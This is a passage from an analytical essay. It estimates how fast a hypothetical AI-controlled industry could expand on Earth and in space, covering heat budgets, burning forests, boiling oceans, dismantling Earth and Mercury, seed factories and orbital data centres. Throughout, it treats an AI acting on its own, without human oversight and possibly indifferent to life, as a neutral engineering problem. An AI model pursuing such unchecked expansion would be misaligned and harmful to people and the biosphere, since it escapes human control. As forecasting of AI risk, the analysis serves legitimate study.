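With a = 2 a year and no delay, industry doubles every four months. A one-year delay cuts the growth rate to 0.85 a year, so doubling takes ten months. With a = 20, which is about the speed of Binder's solar design, the same delay cuts the growth rate to 2.2 a year, and doubling takes nearly four months. So when delays are long, machines ten times as productive make industry grow only two to three times as fast. To double its industry every two weeks, an AI would have to shorten almost every delay in its economy to a few weeks or less.

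One critic of *The Industrial Explosion* noted that a new mine typically takes more than a decade to get from exploration to a feasible project, then nearly two years of planning and more than two and a half of construction. The authors replied that a three-year build time doesn't rule out annual doubling, since an AI could start eight times as many mines every three years. This is correct and consistent with Binder's formula, but the AI would have to pay for all those mines long before they produced anything, and it would need to know where the ore was. It is uncertain how fast the other delays could shrink. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robot crews could finish most large plants in three to six months.

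*Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds high confidence in explosive growth unwarranted because the forecasts extend economic models far beyond the conditions in which they have been seen to work. Someone who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast in which Binder discusses his series, added that he shows an industrial explosion is possible but says very little about how likely it is. The politics of automation matters much less if an expanding AI already controls industry, but the physical doubts remain. They are strongest for the estimates of a few weeks, because nobody has ever run an industry that way.

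### When the heat budget runs out

Each doubling time gives a date at which industry would reach 640 TW, starting from the 20 TW that people use now.

| Type of industry | Doubling time | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Today's methods, all-electric with solar | 17 months | 7 years |
| Today's methods, with construction delays | 14 months | 6 years |
| Early robots and today's machines | 1 year | 5 years |
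| Today's methods and fuels, no human staff | 7 months | 3 years |
| Leaner and older methods | 4 to 8 months | 2 to 3.5 years |
| Minimal solar film | 10 days to a month | 7 weeks to 5 months |

Reorganising the economy would take additional time. The solar film would also have to start from almost nothing. If its makers began with 1 TW, they would need just over nine doublings, which would take about four months at two weeks each. Uncertainty about the heat budget changes the count only to between 4.3 and 5.6 doublings.

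An AI that grew on fossil fuels would reach the one-degree limit a little sooner, because its carbon dioxide would add to the warming. At a growth rate of 1.15 a year, with coal as the main fuel, the five doublings would emit about 1,500 billion tonnes. By the IPCC's best estimate of 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes, this alone would warm the planet by two-thirds of a degree. Heat and carbon dioxide together would reach one degree at about 380 TW, roughly five months earlier than heat alone. Under the stricter limit of 1,700 billion tonnes per degree, which leaves out the gas that the oceans go on absorbing, the AI would reach one degree about another month sooner.

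Once industry reached the cap, it would keep running, but its energy use on Earth would stop growing. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, roughly the average for industrial equipment according to one engineering comment on *The Industrial Explosion*, 640 TW could make about 200 billion tonnes of machinery a year, a hundred times the mass of steel the world now produces. Greater efficiency could raise output further, but the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum of energy, so an AI could gain only about one more doubling in bulk materials. Computing has more room to improve. Growth beyond these efficiency gains would have to happen off Earth.

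### How many doublings a cap gives up

To see what an AI would give up by keeping to the heat limit, suppose it ignored the limit and kept growing on Earth. Published estimates don't go this far, so the figures here are simple arithmetic from standard physical constants. Some could be wrong by a factor of two or three, but a factor of two is only one doubling of growth.

An AI that used only sunlight would soon run out of surface for panels. Panels on all of Earth's land would yield about 6 PW, three doublings above the heat budget, and panels on all land and sea would yield about 20 PW, five doublings above it. An AI without fusion or a great many fission plants would therefore give up at most about five doublings by staying within the heat budget.

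With fusion, industry is limited by how fast the planet can shed heat. A surface at 400 K (127 °C) radiates about 1,450 W/m², or 7.4 × 10¹⁷ W over the whole globe. Sunlight would account for about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ W of that, leaving 6.2 × 10¹⁷ W for industry, which is ten doublings above the budget. If the atmosphere held back 40% of the infrared, as it does now, there would be room for nine doublings.

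Even nine doublings is probably too many while Earth still has oceans. In models, a very hot, wet atmosphere emits no more than about 290 W/m² to space until the ground is well above 1,000 K. Sunlight supplies 240 W/m², so industry could add only about 50 W/m², or 26 PW in total, which is about five doublings above the budget. Past that level the planet has no steady temperature, and the surplus heat goes into the oceans until they have boiled away. To radiate freely at 400 K, an AI would have to remove most of the water vapour or build radiators above it.

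| Limit on industry | Power | Doublings above 640 TW |
|---|---|---|
| Panels cover all land | 6 PW | 3.2 |
| Panels cover all land and sea | 20 PW | 5.0 |
| A wet atmosphere can shed no more heat | 26 PW | 5.3 |
| Surface at 400 K, infrared escapes freely | 620 PW | 9.9 |
| Oceans boil away, one-year doubling | 8 × 10¹⁹ W | 16.9 |
| Oceans boil away, two-week doubling | 2 × 10²¹ W | 21.6 |

### The oceans as coolant

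The last two rows depend on how much heat the oceans can absorb before they boil away. Heating and boiling 1.4 × 10²¹ kg of water takes about 3.6 × 10²⁷ J. An industry whose power doubles every T has released about 1.44 T times its current power as heat. At two weeks per doubling, industry would have boiled away the oceans by the time it reached 2 × 10²¹ W. That is about eleven doublings above the power a 400 K surface could radiate, and the AI would reach it about ten months after passing the heat budget. A slower AI gains fewer doublings from the same water because it releases more heat before reaching any given power.

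In practice an AI would not get nearly so far. The two-week doubling time comes from solar panels, which would run out of surface to cover after five doublings at most. Further growth would need fusion or fission, and Binder ruled out both for fast growth because large plants take a long time to build. The machines would also take up too much room. According to the same engineering comment, today's industrial equipment handles roughly 1 to 10 watts per kilogram, so 2 × 10²¹ W would require at least 400 tonnes of machinery on every square metre of the planet. At one tonne per square metre of land and 10 watts per kilogram, industry would reach 1.5 × 10¹⁸ W, about eleven doublings above the budget.

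Boiling the oceans would also make the machines harder to cool. The steam would press on the surface with about 270 times today's air pressure, which would raise water's boiling point. The last of the ocean would be hotter than 370 °C, too hot to cool an ordinary chip without heat pumps. The oceans would be most useful to an AI with many computers while they were still liquid and cool. Warming them to 100 °C absorbs about 5 × 10²⁶ J, a seventh of the energy needed to boil them away, so stopping there would give up fewer than three of the 21.6 doublings.

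An AI that meant to spare Earth could use the sea as a coolant on a smaller scale. Suppose its industry doubled every two weeks, overshot the heat budget by three doublings to 5 PW, and then shut down or moved seven-eighths of its plants. If the sea absorbed all the heat, the top 100 metres would warm by only about 0.06 °C on average. If the industry stayed at 5 PW for a year, they would warm by about a degree. At 5 PW, the AI would need to pump eight times as much seawater as at the budget, and the warm outflow would kill a lot of marine life along the coasts. Still, an AI whose industry grew very fast could recover perhaps two or three of the doublings it would lose under a strict cap.

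Seawater also holds fusion fuel. About one hydrogen atom in 6,400 is deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and the oceans contain about 5 × 10¹⁶ kg of it. Fusing all of it, along with the by-products that can also fuse, would release some 1.7 × 10³¹ J, which is nearly 5,000 times the heat needed to boil the oceans and about twelve hours of the Sun's output. At 620 PW it would last more than 800,000 years, so reactors would limit an AI long before fuel did. The heat cap would sacrifice little of this energy, since an AI could extract the deuterium, leaving the water almost unchanged, and ship it elsewhere. Fusing it all on Earth within the heat budget would take about 800 million years.

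### The biosphere as fuel

All living things together contain about 550 billion tonnes of carbon, most of it in trees. Burning them would release about 2 × 10²² J, roughly what Earth absorbs from the Sun in two days. Nate Soares estimated from memory, warning that he had not checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of the sunlight that falls on it in a day. That is about right for land, where burning the living matter on an average square metre would release about seven days' worth of sunlight, and a month's worth or more in dense rainforest. The two-day figure is lower because it also averages over the oceans, which hold little living matter.

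Soares's argument holds even if the biosphere is a small source of energy. An AI that is indifferent to life can harvest both the forests and the sunlight, so a forest is worth burning if it yields more energy than it takes to cut down and burn. It almost certainly does, since felling and hauling take a small part of the energy in wood.

The biosphere would be most useful early on. It holds about 33 years of human energy use at today's rate, and fuel-burning power plants take far less energy to build than today's solar farms. An AI growing at 1.15 a year would use about 1.7 × 10²² J on its way to the heat budget, so wood alone could supply nearly all of it. Coal could do the same, since proven reserves hold about as much energy and are far easier to collect. With the solar film, the AI would need only about 10²¹ J for the five doublings, a twentieth of the biosphere's energy.

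At 640 TW, industry would use as much energy in about a year as the whole biosphere holds, and at 6 PW it would do so in about six weeks. Burning the biosphere would release some 2,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, enough to warm the planet by about 0.9 °C. An AI that spared the forests would lose a few weeks of fuel at most, which it could replace with coal or more panels. The greater loss would be the land it could otherwise use for panels.

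### Earth as raw material

Earth has a mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kg, about half the total for the four rocky planets, and an industry under the heat limit would use very little of it. If making a tonne of machinery took ten tonnes of rock, building 200 billion tonnes of machines a year would require about 740 cubic kilometres of rock. Spread over all of Earth's barren land, a year's rock would form a layer less than three centimetres thick. Mines, waste heaps and dust could ruin large regions, but the AI would reach the heat limit long before it ran out of rock.

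Taking the whole planet apart against its own gravity would require about 2.5 × 10³² J, fifteen times the energy in all the deuterium in the oceans. All the sunlight that reaches Earth would take nearly 50 million years to supply this much energy, while the Sun's entire output would supply it in about a week. An AI would therefore have to build most of a collector swarm from other material before it could dismantle Earth.

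Heat would also slow the work of taking Earth apart. If only 1% of the lifting energy ended up as heat in the planet, a surface at 400 K would need about 100,000 years to radiate it away. To go faster, an AI would have to let the ground get much hotter or carry the heat off with the rock. Mercury would be a far easier source of material, since taking it apart needs about 1/140 as much energy in total and about 1/8 as much per kilogram. An AI that left Earth whole would permanently give up half of the Solar System's easily accessible rock, but this would not slow it down while industry is still growing on the ground.

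## Moving heavy industry off Earth early

An AI that kept to the heat budget could continue expanding only by building elsewhere. In 1974 Gerard O'Neill, a physicist at Princeton, proposed large colonies in orbit, whose builders would mine the Moon, throw the ore into space with an electric launcher and smelt it in constant sunlight. Under his proposal, heavy industry would gradually leave Earth, and the planet would recover. *Affordable, rapid bootstrapping of space industry and solar system civilization* (Metzger, Muscatello and colleagues, 2016) cites O'Neill's later estimate that a colony could pay for itself only with more than 10,000 people to do the manufacturing. But he also expected automation, and *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* (2024) quotes him in 1974 as suspecting that very few people would work on building the later colonies.

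Jeff Bezos, founder of the rocket company Blue Origin, has popularised the idea of zoning Earth for homes and light industry and putting heavy industry in space. Dinkin, in *The ultimate solution to global warming*, gives waste heat as the reason to leave, and expects energy growth of 3% a year to push further expansion off Earth within about 300 years. An expanding AI might reach that point in only a few years or months.

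The AI launches a seed factory that mines and refines local rock to build more factories. After enough doublings, the original launch is a negligible part of the total.

### The heat cost of launching

Lifting a kilogram out of Earth's gravity takes about 63 megajoules (MJ), roughly the energy in two litres of petrol. The cargo carries that energy away with it, so it never becomes heat on Earth. Only the energy that the launcher wastes warms the planet. If a share η of the launcher's energy ends up in the cargo, then

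heat left on Earth per kilogram = 63 MJ × (1/η − 1).

Suppose an AI sets aside 10¹⁴ W for launching, about a sixth of the 640 TW budget for one degree of warming. Over a year this is 3.2 × 10²¹ J, and the mass it could lift depends almost entirely on the launcher.

| Launcher | Share of energy that reaches the cargo | Heat left on Earth per kg | Mass lifted in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electric, very efficient | 90% | 7 MJ | 450 billion tonnes |
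| Electric, moderate | 50% | 63 MJ | 50 billion tonnes |
| Electric, poor | 10% | 570 MJ | 5.6 billion tonnes |
| Methane rocket | 3% | 2,100 MJ | 1.5 billion tonnes |

The rocket figures are rough estimates for SpaceX's Starship, which burns about 1,100 tonnes of methane to put roughly 100 tonnes of cargo into low orbit. Sending that cargo out of Earth's gravity would take about three more flights to refuel the ship in orbit. Even so, heat would hardly limit the launch of a seed. Launching 100 tonnes this way would release about 2 × 10¹⁴ J, equal to two seconds of the heat allowance. An electric launcher of moderate efficiency would release less heat than making the machinery, which releases about 100 MJ per kilogram.

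Finished machines launched in bulk would each have to run long enough to spare Earth at least as much heat as their launch released. *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* warns of this "heat debt" for orbital data centres but gives no figures. The repayment time is the launch heat per kilogram divided by the power per kilogram that the machine would have used on Earth. Typical industrial equipment handles at most about 10 watts per kilogram, so it would need nearly seven years to repay the debt if launched by rocket, or 73 days if launched by a moderate electric launcher. A rack of processors, at around 100 watts per kilogram, would need eight months after a rocket launch or one week after an electric one.

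Launching finished machines is too slow for an industry that doubles every few months, because each machine takes seven years to spare Earth as much heat as its launch released. Launching seed factories would work much better, because the machinery they build from local rock adds no launch heat. After ten doublings, the launch heat per kilogram of machinery would be a thousandth of what it was at the start.

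### Rockets, mass drivers and cables

Rockets waste a lot of energy because they have to lift their own fuel. A mass driver, an electric track that speeds up cargo with magnets, leaves the power plant on the ground. Reaching escape speed on Earth at a thousand times the force of gravity would take a track 6.4 km long. That acceleration would be fine for steel but would crush most machinery. At a gentler three times gravity, the track would have to be 2,100 km long. Ten tonnes of air sit above each square metre at sea level, and cargo leaving the track at more than 11 km/s would burn on the way through. The builder would need an airless tube that opened on a high mountain or, better, above most of the atmosphere.

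Mass drivers suit the Moon much better than Earth. The Moon has no air, a kilogram needs only 2.8 MJ to escape, and a track that accelerates cargo at a thousand times Earth's gravity would be less than 300 metres long. *Design Limits on Large Space Stations* describes Justin Lewis-Weber's 2016 proposal for a self-copying lunar factory that would build such a launcher to send parts for solar power satellites into high orbit around Earth. Nobody has yet built a mass driver that reaches orbital speed.

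A space elevator could be even more efficient. Electric climbers would travel up a cable hanging from beyond geostationary orbit, the height at which satellites keep pace with Earth's rotation. The climb to that orbit takes about 48 MJ per kilogram, and Earth's rotation supplies the rest of the energy needed to escape. But the cable would have to be much stronger for its weight than any fibre manufacturers can make in bulk. Existing fibres are probably strong enough for a lunar elevator. An AI starting soon would therefore leave Earth by rocket and launch most of its later material from the Moon or asteroids.

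### Damage to the upper atmosphere

Rockets would harm the ozone layer long before their heat mattered. In the 1990s, researchers flew aircraft through the exhaust trails of large solid-fuel rockets and found almost no ozone left in the trails within an hour of launch. Chlorine from the solid fuel destroys the ozone. The trails soon disperse, and at roughly 300 launches a year the worldwide loss is too small to measure. According to computer models, about 2,000 launches a year with today's mix of fuels would thin the ozone layer by around 0.3%.

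Falling spacecraft also leave metals in the stratosphere. US government scientists who sampled it by aircraft in 2023 found aluminium and other spacecraft metals in about a tenth of its larger sulphuric acid droplets. Nobody has yet measured how these metals affect ozone.

Methane rockets release no chlorine, but returning ships would still harm the ozone layer because the heat of re-entry turns nitrogen and oxygen in the air into nitric oxide, which also destroys ozone. By estimates for the Space Shuttle, a returning vehicle makes about a sixth of its own weight in nitric oxide. If all of it sank to the ozone layer, about 100,000 returns a year by 120-tonne ships would match the natural supply of nitrogen oxides there. That many flights could send only about 2.5 million tonnes of cargo out of Earth's gravity.

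The 1.5 billion tonnes that the heat limit allows would need about 60 million flights a year, and their fuel would emit 180 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, over four times the world's present annual emissions. An AI could make methane fuel from carbon dioxide in the air, but this would produce more waste heat. It could also leave the upper stages in space and bring back only the boosters, which re-enter much more slowly. Still, an AI that wanted to keep the biosphere intact would probably have to limit rockets to millions of tonnes of cargo a year and build electric launchers to move more than that.

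### Seed factories

The main obstacle to a seed factory is getting it to make all of its own parts. Engineers use "closure" to mean the share of a factory that it can make for itself. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982) reports on a 1980 NASA summer study. Its participants found no contradiction in the idea of a self-copying machine, which the mathematician John von Neumann had already worked out in theory. They proposed landing a 100-tonne seed on the Moon that would grow using only local material and known processes, so that people could expand production without adding to the burden on Earth. The factory would copy itself in about a year.

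According to *Space Development and Space Science Together, an Historic Opportunity* (2016), such a factory would reach only 80% closure, so Earth would have to supply the remaining 20% of every new copy. The first copy of a 100-tonne factory would need only 20 tonnes of imports, but ten doublings would bring the total mass to 102,400 tonnes and require more than 20,000 tonnes from Earth. As long as closure is incomplete, the growth rate in space depends on the launch rate from Earth.

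The last few percent of a lunar factory's materials are the hardest to produce locally. A factory designed to use only 18 chemical elements could get them all from about 45 kg of lunar soil per kilogram of machinery. One that used the 84 elements in American industry would have to process nearly 3,000 kg per kilogram. Replacing the rare elements usually makes machines heavier or less efficient, but it may be worthwhile for a factory that mainly builds more factories.

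In some plans, the installation would copy only its simple parts. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a 37-tonne lunar installation with a mass driver, a chemical plant and a machine shop. In three months, the six-tonne chemical plant would produce enough aluminium, iron, silicon and oxygen for the machine shop to make another of each. Doubling in 90 days would be very fast, but the plan doesn't include copying a chip plant.

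Metzger and colleagues at NASA's Kennedy Space Center propose landing 7.7 tonnes of printers, excavators, refineries and robots on the Moon, rather than a complete self-copying factory. These machines would build a cruder second generation out of poor alloys. The second generation would weigh 2.5 times as much as the first for the same work, and each later generation would improve on the one before. Earth would send most of the electronics at first, but lunar factories would make 90% of them by the third generation and all of them by the sixth. Without chip plants on the Moon, the mass launched from Earth would grow exponentially along with the industry.

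| Design | Mass sent from Earth | Time per copy or generation | Share made locally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 lunar installation | 37 t | 90 days | Mass driver, chemical plant, machine shop |
| NASA summer study | 100 t, then 20% of each copy | 1 year | 80% |
| Evolving lunar industry, slow case | 12 t | 2 years | Rises to 100% |
| Evolving lunar industry, fast case | 41 t | 2 years | Rises to 100% |

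In the slow case the Moon ends up with 156 tonnes of equipment and 60 humanoid robots, and in the fast case with 40,000 tonnes and 100,000 robots. The fast case takes about 12 doublings, in under two decades from the first landing. After that, Metzger and colleagues assume that the industry triples every year, doubling every seven or eight months. It would then use more energy than the United States after 11 more years. They call their model very rough and say that a full study would need a much larger group.

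This depends mostly on how fast the machines work. In the model, each printer makes half a kilogram of parts an hour, although commercial printers of the time managed 0.1 to 0.15 kg. At that slower speed, each generation would take up to ten years. Metzger and colleagues expect that casting parts in moulds would solve the problem. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Turyshev (2026) recalculates what the first set of machines could produce. Under the original assumptions, it makes 24.5 tonnes of parts a year. If the printers run at 0.1 kg an hour, the site has sunlight 40% of the time rather than 70%, and a fifth of the parts fail inspection, output drops to 2.24 tonnes. The set would then need nearly three and a half years to make its own weight in parts, compared with less than four months under the original assumptions.

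Total weight can also be misleading. Turyshev points out that each essential kind of equipment has to renew itself, since surplus steel can't replace a missing motor or sensor. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) likewise finds that a lunar factory would need some asteroid material for full closure. It also proposes fission reactors, fuelled from the Moon, for power during the two-week lunar night.

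Limited robot autonomy shaped most of these designs, and an expanding AI would remove that constraint. Metzger and colleagues planned for operators on Earth to control the early robots, with autonomy arriving gradually over the following decades. An AI that could already run factories without people would have that autonomy from the start, but it would still have to make the bearings and chips.

### Taking Mercury apart

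The best-known estimate of how fast a large industry could grow in space is in Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, a paper about sending probes to other galaxies. To power the launches, they propose taking Mercury apart and turning it into a collector swarm around the Sun. Their scheme rests on five assumptions:

- The collectors turn a third of the sunlight they catch into useful power delivered to Mercury.
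- The work starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A tenth of the power lifts material into space, and the rest goes into breaking down rock or is lost.
- Turning the material into working collectors and moving them to their orbits takes five years.
- Half of the planet's material is suitable for collectors.

The scheme grows because collectors power the lifting of rock, which is then made into more collectors. At Mercury's distance from the Sun, a square kilometre of collectors receives about 9 GW and delivers 3 GW, of which 0.3 GW lifts rock. Each kilogram needs about 9 MJ to escape, so this raises some 34 kg a second, or 5 million tonnes in five years. Half of that becomes collectors weighing 3.9 kg per square metre, enough to cover 680 square kilometres after the five-year wait. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be gone in 31 years and 85 days,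 with most of its mass leaving in the last four years.

This figure depends on the growth rate λ, which Binder's formula for industries with construction delays gives as λ = a e^(−λL). With a at about 136 per year and L at five years, λ is just under one per year, so power doubles about every eight months. Taking the whole planet apart then takes about 35 years, which is close enough to the published result that the formula is useful for seeing how each assumption affects it.

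| Change to the assumptions | Time to take Mercury apart |
|---|---|
| None | 35 years |
| Collectors ready in one year | 10 years |
| Collectors ready in 88 days | 3 to 4 years |
| First panels cover 100 km² | 30 years |
| Collectors ten times lighter | 26 years |
| Only 1% of the power lifts rock | 58 years |

The published 31 years depends far more on the five-year processing time than on anything else. Armstrong and Sandberg chose five years as a cautious round number, and they point out that Mercury orbits the Sun in only 88 days. The 31 years is therefore more an illustration of how quickly the loop runs than a forecast, and a fast AI might finish much sooner. But the 31 years begins only once the first panels and a working mine are on Mercury, and a square kilometre of panels weighs 1,000 tonnes even at one kilogram per square metre.

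One early objection to dismantling Mercury for solar collectors was the energy it would take. Popular Science's *Why Turning Mercury Into a Dyson Sphere to Harvest Solar Energy* reports a calculation by the Forbes writer Alex Knapp that recovering this energy would take 174 years. Dismantling the planet takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ J, which the Sun gives off in 79 minutes, so Knapp's figure can be right only if the collectors catch less than a millionth of the Sun's output. A complete swarm of collectors at one-third efficiency would recover the energy in about four hours.

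Heat is a much better objection. In *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, the blogger thequantummilkman points out that the last stage of the scheme would direct a large part of the Sun's power at Mercury. If all of it turned to heat there, the surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away, and machinery would melt long before that. If half the power lifted rock and half became heat, a surface at 4,000 K, about as hot as any known solid can survive, would need some 50 years to shed the heat from dismantling the planet. At 2,000 K it would need 850 years, and at 1,000 K almost 14,000. If nine-tenths of the power became heat on the planet, as it might under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, these times would be nine times longer.

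This probably rules out taking all of Mercury apart in 31 years, but a swarm doesn't need the whole planet. Armstrong and Sandberg think the collectors would be mostly film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Iron film that thin over the entire sphere would use only about 0.1% of Mercury's mass. Even if half the mined rock were waste, lifting all of it would take about 6 × 10²⁷ J. With its surface at 1,000 K, the planet would take about 45 years to shed the heat if half the power were wasted there, or five years if the launchers were 90% efficient and the refining happened in space. Supporting struts and power equipment would add to the mass. Thequantummilkman also suggests mining asteroids, which can cool more easily because they are spread out.

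### Would industry double faster off Earth?

Space offers more sunlight than Earth and unlimited room, and industry there would have no biosphere to protect. The size of the advantage depends on the site's location.

| Place | Average sunlight on a panel | Energy for 1 kg to escape | Shortest practical trip from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright desert on Earth | 250 W/m² | 63 MJ | |
| Sunny peak near the Moon's pole | 950 W/m² | 2.8 MJ | a few days |
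| Mercury | 9,100 W/m² in orbit nearby | 9 MJ | 3 to 4 months |
| Ceres, in the asteroid belt | 180 W/m² | 0.13 MJ | about 15 months |

On a polar peak of the Moon, Binder's solar film would produce nearly four times as much power as in a desert. If nothing else changed, his formula would give a doubling time of five or six days instead of 13, not counting transport and construction delays. But the film is mostly plastic, and lunar soil contains only about 100 grams of carbon per tonne. Extracting enough carbon for one square metre of film would require heating a tonne of soil by hundreds of degrees. That square metre would take more than a month to generate the energy used, though mirrors could supply the heat directly in about a week. An AI would do better to make its panels from glass and metal, or to use the ice at the lunar poles, which contains carbon, nitrogen and hydrogen. Metzger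 and colleagues warn that this ice is limited and recommend moving on to the asteroids as soon as possible.

Asteroids have water, carbon and metals, but the belt receives less sunlight than a desert on Earth, and its materials are far apart. Long trips would slow growth only a little if each site could make everything it needs, because only the first shipment would cause a delay. If every factory depended on parts from elsewhere, each round of growth would include a delay of more than a year, which would slow growth at least as much as Binder's one-year construction delay.

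Industry off Earth would therefore probably double more slowly than industry on the ground at first, perhaps every year or two, and later at least as fast. The slow start matters because industry off Earth would also begin much smaller. At 10 watts per kilogram, matching the 640 TW of industry that Earth could support would take about 64 billion tonnes of equipment. A 100-tonne seed would need 29 doublings to reach that size, while industry on Earth needs only five. Even if both grew at the same speed, a seed launched today would still be 24 doublings behind when Earth reached its limit.

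Sending more mass would reduce the number of doublings needed to 16 for a million tonnes and six for a billion. Rockets could deliver a million tonnes within a year without clearly wrecking the ozone layer, but a billion would need electric launchers on Earth. An AI that planned to spare the planet would have good reason to start building those launchers, and to send its first seeds, well before heat became a problem. Until the seeds reached full closure, its industry on Earth could keep making whatever they couldn't, especially chips.

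### Space industry in late 2026

No one has yet made a part in space from lunar or asteroid material. Spacecraft have brought back less than 130 grams of asteroid material in all. On Earth, researchers have used molten salt at 950 °C to turn imitation lunar soil into oxygen and mixed metals. Turyshev notes that they still have to work out which alloys to make and whether the metals need more refining.

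Repair and manufacturing in orbit are further along. According to Turyshev, a remotely controlled robot called Dextre already swaps 100-kilogram batteries on the outside of the International Space Station. Commercial spacecraft have docked with ageing satellites and taken over their steering. In July 2026 the operator of those spacecraft launched a more capable vehicle with a robotic arm, which had yet to complete a repair by itself. That same month, the European Space Agency retrieved the fourth metal sample from its 180-kilogram printer on the station. NASA cancelled a more ambitious servicing mission, OSAM-1, after technical problems, delays and rising costs.

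Robots have also assembled structures without people, but only on the ground. In NASA's ARMADAS experiments, three robots built a frame a few metres across from identical blocks in about 100 hours of work. Turyshev thinks that, with sustained investment, pilot plants using local resources are a credible goal for the next 10 to 20 years, and that an industry able to renew most of its own equipment would take several decades more. Angel Abbud-Madrid, who directs the Center for Space Resources at the Colorado School of Mines, told Astronomy magazine some years ago that people were nowhere near moving industry into space, and no mission since has changed that.

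## Radiators and off-world computing

Every machine in space needs a radiator large enough to shed its heat. The physics suggests that this is a moderate burden for data centres in orbit, not the fatal obstacle critics often call it, and that weight, repair and the supply of chips matter more.

### How large a radiator has to be

A surface at absolute temperature T emits

P = εσT⁴

watts per square metre. This is the law behind the heat budget, with a factor ε, the emissivity, that compares the surface with a perfect emitter. White spacecraft paint reaches about 0.9. At 300 K (27 °C), one face of a painted panel emits 413 W/m². A flat panel with both faces open to space emits about 830 W/m², so a gigawatt (GW), the power of a very large data centre, needs 1.2 km² of panel.

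A radiator near Earth also absorbs some heat. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimates in *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) that a panel at 20 °C emits 770 W/m² and absorbs 137 W/m² of sunlight and infrared from Earth, leaving 633 W/m². The estimate wrongly assumes that white paint absorbs only 9% of Earth's infrared, as it does of sunlight. A surface absorbs infrared about as well as it emits it, so correcting this lowers the net figure by 50 to 110 W/m². Forethought also has the panel facing the Sun. Turning it edge-on would reduce the heat absorbed by up to 123 W/m², so the two changes roughly cancel.

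Hotter radiators can be much smaller because emission rises with the fourth power of temperature. The table ignores heat the radiators absorb from outside. Its last column is for 1 PW, about fifty times present human energy use.

| Radiator temperature | Heat shed by both faces | Area for 1 GW | Area for 1 PW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 K (27 °C) | 830 W/m² | 1.2 km² | 1.2 million km² |
| 330 K (57 °C) | 1,210 W/m² | 0.83 km² | 830,000 km² |
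| 400 K (127 °C) | 2,600 W/m² | 0.38 km² | 380,000 km² |
| 600 K (327 °C) | 13,200 W/m² | 0.08 km² | 76,000 km² |
| 1,000 K (727 °C) | 102,000 W/m² | 0.01 km² | 10,000 km² |

Computers can't run hot enough to use the lower rows of the table, though a smelter could. According to Forethought, modern processors slow down at about 83 to 85 °C, and their liquid coolant has to be 15 to 25 °C colder than the chip. This limits the coolant to perhaps 40 to 60 °C.

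A heat pump could make the radiator hotter than the chips. Moving heat Q from temperature T_c up to T_h takes at least Q × (T_h/T_c − 1) of work, and real heat pumps need about twice as much. For each kilowatt of computing, going from 330 K to 400 K would therefore take around 0.4 kW of electricity. The radiator would shrink by about 0.3 m², but the solar panels would have to grow by about 1.7 m² to power the pump. Forethought also concludes that heat pumps are not worth using.

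Solar panels near Earth deliver about 250 to 300 W/m², so a computer in orbit needs several times as much solar panel as radiator. It may not even need a separate radiator. A panel that faces the Sun at Earth's distance absorbs roughly 1,200 W/m², and its two faces can emit that much at about 58 °C. Chips spread over its back would add no heat, because their electricity comes from the same sunlight. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a similar satellite that links neighbouring processors with half a metre of copper cable. At 0.87 times Earth's distance from the Sun, the panel would settle at about 83 °C, which is too hot for this design, and the chips would need their own radiators.

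### Mass per kilowatt

Varma, in *Musk's Space Data Centers Are a Bet That Moore's Law Stays Slow*, agrees with critics that it is harder to get rid of heat in orbit than on Earth, but points out that this doesn't make orbital data centres uneconomic. A radiator's weight matters more than how well it cools. Varma assumes 5 kg/m². Forethought expects 2.4 to 3.6 kg/m² including pipes and pumps, or about 3 to 6 kg per kilowatt of heat. The International Space Station's radiators weigh about 77 kg per kilowatt, but they date from the 1990s, run much colder, and had little commercial reason to be light. Carbon-fibre panels that NASA built and tested on the ground suggest about 11 kg per kilowatt. Nobody has flown radiators as light as Forethought expects at the size a data centre would need.

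For an expanding AI, mass per kilowatt determines the pace of growth as well as the cost. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, the figure used earlier for industrial equipment, a satellite of 14 kg per kilowatt takes 1.4 billion joules to make for each kilowatt it supplies, which it generates in 17 days. Launching it to low orbit burns about another 600 megajoules of rocket fuel per kilogram. That raises the time needed to generate the energy invested to nearly four months, and the shortest possible doubling time to about two and a half months.

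| Hardware | Mass per kilowatt | Payback if made in space | Payback if launched by rocket |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's AI1, as announced | 14 kg | 17 days | 4 months |
| Starlink v2 mini, a communications satellite | 21 kg | 24 days | 5 to 6 months |
| Orbital data centre, Harper's reference design | 41 kg | 7 weeks | 11 months |
| Space Station radiators alone | 77 kg | 3 months | 21 months |

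The third row comes from *The $200/kg Threshold* (Harper, 2026), which estimates 21 to 78 kg per kilowatt of useful computing for a whole data centre. All the payback times are underestimates, because making chips takes far more energy per kilogram than making steel parts. Even so, the table shows why rockets can start an industry in space but can't sustain a fast one. An industry that relied on hardware from Earth would double every few months at best, while one that used local rock could double in weeks if factories there could make all its hardware.

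A petawatt of orbital computing would weigh 14 to 41 billion tonnes on these figures. Industry on Earth at the heat limit could make that much equipment in one to three months, but getting it into space would take far longer, because protecting the ozone layer limits launches to millions of tonnes a year.

### Heat that comes back from low orbit

*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration* describes off-world computing as a thermal quarantine zone that keeps waste heat away from the biosphere. In low orbit, however, a substantial share of that heat would still reach Earth. Most planned orbital data centres would fly a few hundred kilometres up in a dawn-dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night and so stays in almost constant sunlight. Their panels would be perpendicular to the ground, and at 550 km about a quarter of the infrared from a panel in that position hits Earth.

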